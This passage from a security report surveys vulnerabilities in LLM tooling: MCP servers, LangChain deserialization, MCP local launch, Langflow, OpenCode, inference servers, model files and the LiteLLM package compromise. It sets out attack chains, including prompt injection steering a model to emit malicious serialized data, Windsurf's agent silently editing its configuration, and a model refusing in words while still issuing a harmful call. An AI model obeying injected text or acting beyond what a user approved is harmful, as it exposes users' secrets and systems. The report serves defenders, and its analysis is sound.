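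The Google case has the best documentation. It concerns MCP Toolbox, which connects AI applications to databases and other services. A developer can set up a tool that sends requests to a chosen web service and lets the model fill in part of the path. According to MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), an official record that Google itself supplied, the Toolbox did some basic cleaning of these values. The attack got around it as follows:

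1. The attacker, or text that the attacker has placed where the model will read it, supplies a specially written path.
2. The Toolbox sends the request to the web service that the developer chose.
3. The path makes that service reply with a redirect, an instruction to go to another address.
4. The Toolbox follows the redirect without checking it, and the new address can be inside the private network.

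The Toolbox needed to check the first address, every redirect, and the IP address of each machine before contacting it. Checking only the first address would not have been enough, because that address was legitimate.

The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google rated its severity 8.0. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's database, had no independent score when it appeared at the end of July. MITRE's record credits Mohiuddin with the discovery and includes a US government assessment that lists exploitation as "none". That assessment dates from the day the record was published, so it cannot rule out later attacks. According to Stanciuc, Google's fix lets the Toolbox allow or block ranges of addresses and guards against a domain name that switches to a different address after the check.

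The details of the JPMorgan case come from Mohiuddin alone. He says the bank's open-source code included a documentation search server with two tools that fetched pages. One accepted only domains on an approved list, while the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that, he says, never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. If so, the bank introduced the flaw when it added a feature, even though its developers had written the right check for the other tool. Mohiuddin rates the severity as medium and says JPMorgan confirmed the finding and deployed a fix.

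His statement that five US federal MCP servers still have unresolved findings likewise rests on his word.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams that shared no code would keep making the same mistake. The five cases fit that prediction. They are weaker evidence of how common the mistake is, because he was looking for it. Estimating a rate would also require knowing how many servers he examined and found safe.

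### Checks that exist but fail

FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, documents a function that checks URLs thoroughly. It accepts only HTTPS URLs, looks up the IP address for the domain name, and rejects the address if it is in a blocked range. The function then connects to the IP address it checked instead of looking up the name again, because an attacker who controls the name could point it to an internal machine between the two lookups. This attack is called DNS rebinding. The function also refuses redirects and limits the size and duration of the download.

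Developers who write such a check themselves can easily leave a gap. ToolHive, a program for running MCP servers, blocked a list of private addresses that omitted a newer format for representing the same addresses. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54450* (2026) explains that ToolHive therefore treated some internal addresses as public on networks that translate between the two formats. In mcp-fetch-server, the SSRF flaw was in the functions used to validate addresses. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) rates that flaw 9.2 and lists it as not known to be exploited. Users need version 1.2.0 or later.

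Markdownify, which converts web pages to plain text with simple formatting, originally checked only that the model had supplied an address. After the SSRF report, a contributor added code to refuse private addresses and anything other than ordinary web links. A user then pointed out that the new check had the same gaps as the third-party code it relied on.

### Guidance in the description or limits in the code

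Shi and colleagues take the Markdownify patch as a sign that repairing servers one by one is slow and unreliable. They propose putting security guidance in the tool's description, where the model reads it before writing a call. Of 1,856 tools on 100 popular servers, only 7% had a description that mentioned any security restriction, while 65% had one that stated just the basic function.

The SpellSmith system identifies what a tool could do if misused and adds warnings to its description. It also gives the model an extra turn to reconsider each call before it runs. The researchers report that only 0.13% of 792 malicious prompts designed to exploit unchecked arguments succeeded. They consider the method about as effective as repairing the code, and much cheaper.

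That comparison holds only for attacks that go through a model. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who influences the prompt, whereas Padilla considers one who sends requests directly to a server on the internet. No model reads the description in that case, so the guidance has no effect. Similarly, He and colleagues observe that attackers can exploit flaws in servers without involving an LLM. Even when a model is involved, the LangGraph transcript shows that it can refuse in words and still produce the call.

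A model also cannot have all the information needed to check an argument, because it reviews the argument before the call. The IP address behind a domain name, for example, may change before the server connects. The server can check the address when it connects and refuse the connection. A restricted database account or a network rule can likewise enforce a limit that the model cannot control, though it does so outside the tool's own code.

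The people who write and run the servers are currently responsible for these limits. Akamai notes that MCP leaves developers to decide how a server authenticates its users and what privileges it has. Anthropic took a similar position in a separate dispute over how MCP starts local servers, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*.

Adding a warning to a tool's description is still useful because it is easy and may prevent some attacks while users wait for a patch. A precise description also helps with testing. If a developer writes that a tool reads only files in the notes folder, ToFu can test whether the code follows that rule. With only "reads a file" as the description, neither ToFu nor a human reviewer can tell whether opening the password file is a bug.

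## Flaws in agent frameworks, connector libraries and clients

LLM applications share a lot of code, including frameworks that store conversations and pass messages between components, libraries that connect to MCP servers, and clients that sign in to those servers. A mistake in one tool affects only that tool's users, but a mistake in shared code can affect every application that uses the faulty function, even if the application's own tools check every argument.

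Developers may not realise which shared code they depend on. LangGraph, a framework for agents that follow structured workflows, builds on LangChain, so an application written with LangGraph can inherit a flaw in LangChain. TechRadar's *LangChain framework hit by several worrying security issues* puts the two projects' combined downloads at more than 60 million a week. The number of applications using them is far smaller, because automated systems often download a package again each time they rebuild a program. Even after a fix is released, each application stays vulnerable until someone updates its copy of the library.

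Early research on these frameworks concentrated on functions that run code on purpose. Some frameworks, for example, run short programs that the model writes to do calculations. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMSmith, a tool that traces calls through framework source code to find such functions, then tests whether prompts can exploit them in real applications. The published version reports 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. All but one allowed remote code execution, where an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine.

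Developers can see that a function for executing code is dangerous, but several later flaws were in functions that look harmless, such as those that save a message or open a sign-in page.

### How saved text became a LangChain object

A running program holds its data as objects, which combine values with code that acts on them. The program converts an object to text to store it (serialization) and converts the text back to use the object again (deserialization). A deserialization flaw lets an attacker's data become an object in the running program without adequate checks.

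LangChain marks the objects it saves with a reserved key, "lc". When it loads saved data, it rebuilds anything with that key as an object and leaves the rest as plain data. Ordinary data might happen to contain the same key, so the saving functions should escape it, which means wrapping it so that the loader treats it as text. They did not. GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), a copy of LangChain's own advisory, describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2025-68664. An attack could work like this:

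1. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, such as a chat message or a web page.
2. The model follows them and includes data with the reserved key in its response. Certain fields of a response, meant for metadata and extra options, can hold structured data of this kind.
3. LangChain saves the response without escaping the key.
4. LangChain later loads the saved response and builds whatever object the attacker described.

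The saved response carries the attack, because part of its data came from the model and an attacker can influence what the model writes. A developer could reasonably have assumed that loading the response was safe, since the application had saved it itself.

Many applications performed the last two steps without their developers asking for them. The advisory lists 12 affected uses, including message histories, some caches, and an older version of the function that streams events to the user while an agent works. The newer version was not vulnerable.

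Yarden Porat, a researcher at Cyata, found the flaw while examining how LangChain loads data. He explains that the mistake was hard to spot because the saving function was missing a step rather than containing bad code (Cyata, 2025). It had gone unnoticed for two and a half years.

### What the flaw exposed

The most serious consequence was the theft of secrets. Applications often keep API keys in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. A saved LangChain object can refer to a key by name, and the loader fills in the key, so it doesn't have to appear in the file. This is sensible for a developer's own objects, but the flaw let an attacker create the reference and have the loader replace it with the real key. The setting that allowed this replacement was on by default.

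The attacker still had to get the key out. In some applications, the loaded data would go back into the conversation, where the attacker might read it. Cyata also found a way that did not require seeing the model's responses. LangChain could load a connector class for Amazon's model service that sends a web request as soon as a program creates an instance of it. An attacker could choose the request's destination and include a secret in it.

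LangChain already restricted which classes the loader could create before the fix. The advisory names three trusted groups of classes, but Cyata says the default list also covered partner packages, including the Amazon one, and the silent theft it describes depends on that. Most of the permitted classes do nothing harmful when created.

Some reports went further, such as SiliconANGLE's *Critical ‘LangGrinch’ vulnerability in langchain-core puts AI agent secrets at risk* (2025), which warned of possible remote code execution "under certain conditions". LangChain could load prompt templates in Jinja2, a format that can run Python code when a program fills in the template. Cyata could not get code to run just by loading a template. The application would then have to use the attacker's template, and Porat only suspected that a more direct route existed.

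The advisory does not list code execution among the flaw's effects, although it warns about Jinja2 templates, which are now blocked by default. The flaw's severity score of 9.3 reflects a high risk to confidentiality, a low risk of altered data and no risk to availability, which fits stolen keys better than a complete takeover.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), a copy of the official record, includes an assessment that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made on December 24, 2025, the day after publication. The assessment lists exploitation as "poc", meaning that a demonstration existed but CISA knew of no attacks. Attacks could easily have begun later, since the advisory contained a working example.

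### The fixed versions, and a second repair

LangChain's maintainers acknowledged the report within a day and published a fix in less than three weeks. Besides escaping the key, they stopped loading secrets from environment variables by default and narrowed the list of classes the loader accepts. These changes broke some existing applications, but they limit the damage from any similar mistake.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists the affected versions. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) describes a closely related flaw in the JavaScript edition, which is separate code but used the same kind of marker and had the same gap. An attacker could obtain secrets if the application had the corresponding setting on.

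The Python library needed another fix in May 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) explains that some older functions still accepted a wider range of objects than they needed, and that specially structured data could bypass the new escaping. An application was exposed only if it took structured data from outsiders and passed it to LangChain without checking its structure. Applications that reduced each user's input to plain text were unlikely to be vulnerable.

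| Package | Flaw | Severity | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langchain-core (Python) | CVE-2025-68664 | 9.3 | Before 0.3.81, and from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5 | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| @langchain/core (JavaScript) | CVE-2025-68665 | 8.6 | Before 0.3.80, and from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.1.8 | 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 |
| langchain-core (Python) | CVE-2026-44843 | 8.2 | Before 0.3.85, and from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.3.3 | 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 |

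Python users who updated in December 2025 therefore had to update again. They also need to check the version of langchain-core itself, because other LangChain packages install it automatically and it has its own version number.

### MCP's local command launch

LangChain's maintainers accepted that CVE-2025-68664 was a flaw, but MCP's developers and the security company OX Security disagree about whether another piece of shared code is flawed.

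When an MCP server runs on the same computer as the host, the two exchange messages through standard input and output (STDIO), the text channels that every program has. The host's configuration contains the command that starts the server, such as one that runs a Python file, and MCP's official software development kits (SDKs) pass that command to the operating system.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* points out that the official MCP SDKs will run any command, whether or not it starts an MCP server. If it doesn't, the SDK returns an error, but only after running the command. This happens in every programming language they support. Libraries such as FastMCP and LangChain's MCP adapters pass the command along unchanged, so applications built on them behave the same way.

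This is harmless if the developer wrote the command, but a user who can edit the command can run any program on the machine that hosts the application. According to ITPro, the researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an application that let users configure their own local servers. They suspected LangChain's adapters, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's code.

OX Security found six live services on which it could run commands. Its published cases differ in how the attacker's command reached the launch function:

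| Product | Who could supply the command | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Letta, a platform for agents with memory | A logged-in user | The web page did not offer local servers, but the company's server still accepted them |
| Langflow, a visual tool for building agents | Any visitor | Langflow gave a session token to people who had not logged in |
| Flowise, another agent builder | A user who could configure an MCP server | Flowise allowed only certain commands, but one of them could start other programs |
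| Windsurf, a code editor | The author of a web page | The editor's agent added a server to the configuration file, and the editor started it |

Exploiting the Windsurf flaw, CVE-2026-30615, did not require a malicious user. The victim copied a prompt from an attacker's website, which then gave Windsurf different content containing hidden instructions. Windsurf's agent changed the configuration without first showing the victim the changes, and the new command ran immediately.

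### How many systems the launch function exposes

Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports OX's estimates of the flaw's scale: more than 200 open-source projects, 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total.

These figures are best read as upper limits. An application can include the launch function and still be safe if its developer fixed the command in the code. A server that anyone can reach over the internet may not let anyone edit its configuration. OX Security used a search engine for connected devices to find 915 Langflow installations on the public internet, but it did not test each one.

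The firmer evidence is the six services on which the researchers ran commands, together with more than 30 disclosures and at least ten CVE identifiers for individual projects. This shows that experienced developers kept making the same mistake.

### Whether the launch function is a vulnerability

Anthropic declined to change the function and called it expected behaviour, as did LangChain. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later revised its security policy to advise caution with STDIO servers and state that application developers are responsible for using them safely.

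That argument works well for a program on a person's own computer. Anyone who types a command into a desktop application could have run it directly, and starting a local server means running a program. ARMO, another security company, accepts that OX's findings are real but notes that code editors, Git and package installers have long run commands from configuration files. Removing the MCP launch function would do little to protect a developer whose agent can edit those other files.

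This argument is much weaker for a hosted service, where the person entering the command does not own the machine and the owner never sees a request for approval. Letta and Langflow were both in this position. The argument also depends on the host prompting for permission properly, which Windsurf did not do. Even so, Letta, Langflow and Windsurf could each fix the problem in their own code. An application can usually check whether a command came from the developer or a stranger, which an SDK cannot do.

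OX Security's strongest argument is that the defaults were unsafe, since nothing in the code warned developers that a configuration field could run any command. OX Security suggested that developers list the permitted commands in advance or set an option whose name makes the danger plain. Either measure would have drawn attention to the risk with little effort, but would not have been reliable alone. A developer in a hurry may switch the option on, and Flowise's list of permitted commands failed. A hosted service would do better to reject locally launched servers or run each customer's servers in an isolated environment.

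The company claims that the flaw allows command execution on any system with a "vulnerable MCP implementation". This claim is narrower than it sounds, because an implementation is vulnerable only if an untrusted person can influence the command. The official SDKs alone do not create that condition.

### Langflow's automatic login

In Langflow, IBM's open-source product for building agents, a weak login can make other flaws worse. Users connect components on a screen to create workflows, called flows, which often contain API keys and database passwords.

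*Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a security bulletin that IBM published on October 28, 2026, about four flaws in Langflow's own code. Two of the flaws have a severity score of 9.8, and attackers can exploit them without an account.

CVE-2026-93680 concerns Langflow's automatic login option, which treats every visitor as a superuser, an account with full control, without asking for a password. The option suits someone trying Langflow on a laptop but is dangerous on a server that strangers can reach. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that a request from someone without an account returned a complete superuser session. Earlier fixes made the session tokens expire sooner, but Langflow still issued them to anonymous visitors, so an attacker whose token expired could presumably request another.

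In its findings on the launch function, OX Security had already reported that Langflow gave session tokens to anonymous visitors. OX Security contacted the maintainers on January 11, 2026 and received a direct acknowledgement on March 18. The October flaw appears to involve the same basic weakness.

CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run code on the server. Cornelißen, citing The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), reports that one of the two critical Langflow flaws works through the function that lists MCP tools. This must be CVE-2026-110186, since the other flaw concerns login. Listing tools sounds harmless, so an administrator who saw such a request in a log would have little reason to worry.

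Trent describes the two flaws as a chain, in which an attacker first obtains a superuser session and then runs code. IBM scored each flaw as exploitable without an account, so disabling automatic login may not prevent exploitation of the second. IBM offers no workaround, so users of the affected versions, 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, need to upgrade to 1.13.0, which had been available since October 22.

The anonymous session also makes Langflow's less severe flaws more dangerous. According to Cornelißen, the same bulletin covers CVE-2026-110193, which has a score of 8.8 because the attacker needs an account. That requirement offers no protection if Langflow gives an account to anyone who asks. An attacker can make Langflow's built-in assistant write and submit a component containing operating-system commands, so the model's output again reaches a part of the program that runs code.

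The same reasoning applies to at least two other command-execution flaws that formally require a login. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* describes CVE-2026-17625. *Langflow 1.8.3 and 1.9.0*, an entry in a vulnerability scanner's catalogue, lists CVE-2026-105740, which uses the local launch function that OX Security had criticised.

### Attacks on Langflow

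By November 3, nobody had reported attacks using the two critical flaws, and Cornelißen notes that neither was in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. A public module for Metasploit, a widely used program for testing attacks, could already exploit the login flaw. The module only lists the available MCP tools and runs no code, but it makes vulnerable servers easier to find.

Administrators had good reason to hurry, because attackers had exploited at least four other Langflow flaws earlier in the year. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) covers two of them. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) and Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) describe the others.

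| Flaw | What the attacker can do | Account needed | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | Run code on the server | No | In CISA's catalogue from March 25 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Run another user's flow | Yes | Observed on June 25 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Run code on the server | No | Reported by July 24 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Run code on the server | No | Reported by September 1 |
| CVE-2026-93680 | Obtain a superuser session | No | None reported by November 3 |
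| CVE-2026-110186 | Run code on the server | No | None reported by November 3 |

CVE-2026-55255 let a logged-in Langflow user run someone else's flow by supplying its identifier, because versions before 1.9.2 didn't check who owned the flow. Researchers at the security company Sysdig saw one attacker use this flaw and CVE-2026-33017 against the same installation in the same week. After taking over a flow, the attacker sent it a prompt asking for its API keys.

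According to Sysdig, as reported by Help Net Security, an attacker might want both the code-execution flaw and the ownership flaw when targeting a hosted service. Such a service may keep each customer's code in a separate sandbox, and an attacker who can run code in one sandbox may not be able to leave it. The ownership flaw lets the attacker cross that boundary because Langflow itself runs the victim's flow, using the victim's passwords. On a server with a single owner, running code already gives access to everything the ownership flaw could reach.

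Frequent updates have not kept Langflow's users safe for long. In August, IBM (2026) told them to install version 1.11.2 to fix a minor SSRF flaw, but that version contained both of the critical flaws disclosed in October. An attacker who has already copied keys can also still use them after an update. Cornelißen advises administrators to replace every key and password stored in an installation that was open to the internet.

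### A server that attacks its client

In the Langflow cases, outsiders attack a server. A malicious server can also attack the software that connects to it, even if the user never calls any of the server's tools.

OpenCode is a coding agent that can connect to remote MCP servers. Some servers require the user to sign in with OAuth, and the server then tells the client which web page to open. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) describes how a server could misuse this step:

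1. A developer adds a remote MCP server to OpenCode and starts to sign in.
2. The server supplies an address for the sign-in page, with a command hidden in it.
3. OpenCode passes the address to a helper package that opens the browser.
4. On Windows, the helper puts the address into a PowerShell command without escaping it, and PowerShell (the Windows command line) runs the attacker's part as well.

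The attacker's code can then access the same files and passwords as the developer. The attack does not involve the model. The flaw also affected the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows. On macOS and ordinary Linux, OpenCode opened the browser without using a command line.

Accepting only ordinary web addresses, as many programs do to try to prevent such attacks, would not have worked here because the malicious address was a valid HTTPS one. The helper had to stop treating the address as part of a command.

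OpenCode inherited the flaw from a widely used package called "open". The package's maintainers received a report of the risk in 2023 and fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode still used an older release. The flaw closely resembled the one in mcp-remote from July 2025, so a developer who had followed either case could have known what to look for.

Pillar Security, which found the OpenCode flaw, proposed a severity score of 9.8. That seems a little high, because a 9.8 normally means the victim does not have to do anything, whereas this attack works only if the developer has added the server and then starts a sign-in. Opening a session is not enough. However, the server may have been safe when the developer added it, and an attacker could later take it over or acquire its domain name after the original owner gives it up.

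Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, does not consider this a vulnerability in its product. Its security policy places any MCP server that a user configures outside its "trust boundary", so the company does not undertake to prevent attacks by such servers. Anthropic gave OX Security a similar answer, but the argument is less convincing here. Unlike the user of a local server, who agrees to run a program, a developer who signs in to a remote server agrees to open a web page and has no reason to expect that the server can run commands on their computer.

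Anomaly fixed the flaw anyway, in version 1.18.33 on September 28, a month after Pillar reported it. It described the change as routine maintenance and did not request a CVE identifier or publish an advisory, although it had done so for other OpenCode flaws that year. Vulnerability scanners rely on those records, so they will not warn anyone who still has an affected version. The Hacker News lists the affected versions as 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. It advises Windows users to check their version themselves and, if they cannot update, to remove any remote servers they have not vetted.

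## Flaws in model-serving software and model files

Frameworks and clients assemble a prompt, and an inference server runs the model on it. Companies that run their own server with open-source software such as vLLM, SGLang or NVIDIA's Triton have to install security updates themselves. An attacker who takes over the server may be able to copy the model, read users' prompts and change the answers in every application that relies on the server.

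### From request to answer

Inference servers differ, but most handle a chat request in roughly this order:

1. The server reads the request, which contains the conversation, any tool metadata and settings such as the maximum length of the answer.
2. It applies the chat template, a short program that comes with the model. The template joins the messages into one text and adds the role tags that the model saw in training. The server then splits the text into tokens.
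3. It decodes any images or audio, sometimes after downloading them from an address in the request. Some servers also accept embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes from tokens, in place of text.
4. The process that received the request passes the work to other processes. These may be on other machines, because a large model can need several graphics processors.
5. The model produces tokens, and the server turns them back into text for the caller. If something fails, the caller gets an error message.

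| Step | What an attacker may control | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | Any field | Extreme values exhaust memory or crash the server |
| Chat template | The messages, and the template itself if the attacker made the model file | Code in the template runs on the server |
| Media and embeddings | A file, an address or a set of numbers | Memory errors, or SSRF when the server downloads from the address |
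| Passing work on | Internal messages, if the attacker can reach the channel | The receiving process runs the attacker's code |
| Returning the answer | Input that causes an error | The error message reveals internal details |

An attacker with only a chat window can reach several of these steps, because the application forwards the attacker's text and images. Sending embeddings or internal messages usually requires direct access to the server. Many servers reuse work from earlier prompts, so differences in response time can reveal something about other users' prompts.

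### A flaw that spread through copied code

Several servers passed data between the processes in step 4 using ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs, and pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call almost any Python function, so whoever writes the pickle can run code on the machine that loads it. ZeroMQ's Python library has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step.

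In 2024, the security company Oligo Security noticed this function in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications with its Llama models. *ShadowMQ*, by Oligo Security, explains that Llama Stack did not check who had sent a message, so anyone who could connect to the socket (the network connection point) could run code on the server. This attack does not involve the model, unlike the one on LangChain's deserialization flaw.

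The researchers then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied whole files between some of these projects. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) describes Meta's flaw as the root cause, but Oligo Security's examples of copying all start with vLLM. Meta's developers may have made the same mistake independently, since the convenience function makes it easy to make.

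By November 2025, the projects had responded in quite different ways:

| Software | CVE identifier | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack |
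| SGLang | None given | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research framework | None given | No fix |

Meta and Modular removed the cause of the flaw by switching to JSON and msgpack, which store only data. NVIDIA's check blocks messages from anyone without a secret key that the sender and receiver share, but an attacker who takes over a process that holds the key can still send harmful messages. vLLM's change presumably doesn't protect anyone who still runs the old engine. As with OpenCode, scanners that rely on CVE records would have missed the flaws in SGLang and Sarathi-Serve.

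The danger depends mostly on who can reach the socket, which a single severity score cannot measure. The Hacker News gives two scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting such attacks, found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet and says some clearly belonged to production inference servers. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so this is not a count of vulnerable servers. Oligo demonstrated code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but mentions no real attacks through the flaw. Operators can greatly reduce the risk by restricting the socket to a private network.

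### A memory error in vLLM

Python checks memory bounds automatically, so most Python code cannot write to the wrong part of memory. Inference servers do their heavy calculations in faster languages such as C++, where a missing check can let an attacker's input overwrite unrelated data.

vLLM's Completions API, which can accept embeddings in place of a text prompt, had a memory-corruption flaw. The caller sends the embeddings as a tensor, a grid of numbers that vLLM's underlying library, PyTorch, uses for calculations. A sparse tensor saves space by listing only the non-zero values and their positions. vLLM expands it into a full grid before using it, writing each value at its stated position. If an attacker gave a position outside the grid, the value would overwrite something else in the server's memory.

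PyTorch can check the positions, but since version 2.8.0 it has not done so by default. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) traces the flaw to this change and to vLLM's failure to validate the tensor. vLLM's tests could easily have missed the problem because ordinary tensors still worked.

The official record, MITRE's *VLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025), describes a crash as likely and remote code execution as possible. A crash alone would interrupt every application that uses the server. The record gives a severity score of 8.8 and lists the affected versions as 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1. A US government assessment in the record rated exploitation as "none" on November 24, 2025, three days after publication.

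The sources differ on whether the attacker needs an account. MITRE's record lists low privileges as a requirement, while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* calls the route unauthenticated. Both could be true of different installations, because some operators require an API key and others rely on a private network. Users would not be able to send such a tensor through an application that accepts only text and builds the request itself.

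### How a leaked name exposed NVIDIA's Triton

Triton can run models from several machine-learning frameworks. It passes each request to a backend, a component that handles one framework. The Python backend is one of the most popular, and some other backends use it internally. The Python backend's C++ part exchanges data through shared memory with a separate process that runs the model's code. The shared memory region has a long, unique name that outsiders are not supposed to know.

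Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an attacker could learn the name and misuse it:

1. The attacker sends an unusually large request, which causes an error. The error message contains the full name of the internal region.
2. Triton lets clients register their own shared memory, so that large inputs and outputs do not have to travel over the network. The attacker registers the internal region by its name, and Triton accepts it without checking whom it belongs to.
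3. The attacker sends ordinary requests that use this region for input and output. Triton then reads from and writes to the backend's private memory on the attacker's behalf.
4. The attacker changes the data structures or queued messages there to try to take control of the server.

An attacker needs no account for any of this. As with Anthropic's Git server, the first flaw looks minor by itself. The leaked name was dangerous because another part of Triton relied on it staying secret.

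Wiz, a cloud security company, did not publish the details of the last step, so outsiders have less evidence for the takeover than for the access to memory. NVIDIA states only that an attack using the main flaw, CVE-2025-23319, "might lead to remote code execution", according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), a Spanish government copy of the entry, which gives a severity score of 8.1. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) lists the attack's complexity as high, which lowers the score. A Wiz researcher said there was no evidence of real attacks in August 2025, according to Dataconomy's *Wiz finds exploit chain in Nvidia AI inference software* (2025).

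Wiz reported the chain on May 15, 2025, and NVIDIA released fixes on August 4. Operators need version 25.07 or later of both the server and the Python backend. The chain's other two flaws are CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334. SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA fixed more than a dozen flaws in the same bulletin.

Researchers found a separate flaw in Triton's shared memory for the Pwn2Own hacking contest. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server LoadFromSharedMemory Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) explains that it let an attacker without an account read past the end of a data structure. Combined with other flaws, it could help the attacker run code as root, the account with full control of the machine. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation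 for August 2026* (2026) lists the Linux version of Triton among the products that needed another security update.

### Code inside a model file

An attacker can target a model server without sending it anything, by getting someone to download a malicious model. The download usually contains more than the model's numerical weights, and some file formats can carry code.

PyTorch traditionally saved models with pickle, the same format behind the ShadowMQ flaws. Loading such a file can run an attacker's code before anyone types a prompt. The model may still work normally afterwards, so a user who tests its answers would have no reason to suspect an attack.

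Chat templates can also carry malicious code. An early example was CVE-2024-34359 in llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, popular software for running models on ordinary computers. llama.cpp's GGUF files contain a model's weights, settings and chat template. In 2024, llama-cpp-python filled in that template with Jinja2, the same template system that complicated LangChain's flaw, without restricting what the template could do. An attacker could publish a copy of a popular model with only its template changed to include malicious code. When a user loaded the file and started a chat, the code ran with the user's permissions.

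The flaw had a severity score of 9.6. The maintainers fixed it in version 0.2.72 by running templates in Jinja2's sandbox, which blocks access to the parts of Python that an attacker would need.

Safer formats have removed the most direct danger. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of models, created safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and a short description of how to arrange them, so loading a file does not run any code from it. Recent versions of PyTorch also block most kinds of object from being rebuilt from a pickle file by default, although users can turn this off.

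These measures still leave several risks, including malicious chat templates. A model in the safetensors format normally comes with a chat template in a separate file, and the server needs a template to format conversations. A sandbox can stop the template from running commands, but the template still produces the text that the model reads. A malicious one could add instructions to every conversation, and neither the user nor the application's developer would see them in the request. Comparing the template with the original developer's copy would expose the change.

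Some models with unusual designs also need their own Python code. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs that code only if the user turns on an option, but a user who wants to try the model has a reason to do so. The program that reads a file can also contain memory errors, and the vLLM case shows that plain numbers can trigger one. Finally, someone may have trained the weights to make the model behave badly in certain situations, which a scan for executable code would not detect.

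### The altered LiteLLM packages

An attacker can also get code onto a server by altering a package its operator installs. LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that gives applications one interface to more than 100 models. A gateway is an attractive target because it usually holds API keys for all the providers it connects to.

On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two altered versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which most Python developers install software. Attackers had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process, and this exposed a publishing token, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Datadog Security Labs connects the attack to a wider campaign called TeamPCP, which three days later compromised telnyx, a package for telephone services.

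The attacker seems to have uploaded the packages directly, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the source code on GitHub remained clean, so a developer who reviewed it before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

Both packages had malicious code in one of the gateway's files, which ran when a program loaded that part of LiteLLM. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM. The code searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

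Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital (2026) says in an alert that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, which found that they were available for 46 minutes and downloaded 46,996 times. LiteLLM's advice to users is more cautious than its estimate and applies to anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00. That was when the team and PyPI had finished deleting the files, according to Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*.

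The number of victims is hard to judge from downloads because automated systems may have downloaded the package many times. Some people who never chose LiteLLM probably installed it through other packages. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the altered releases to be installed. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, was safe because it specified exact versions.

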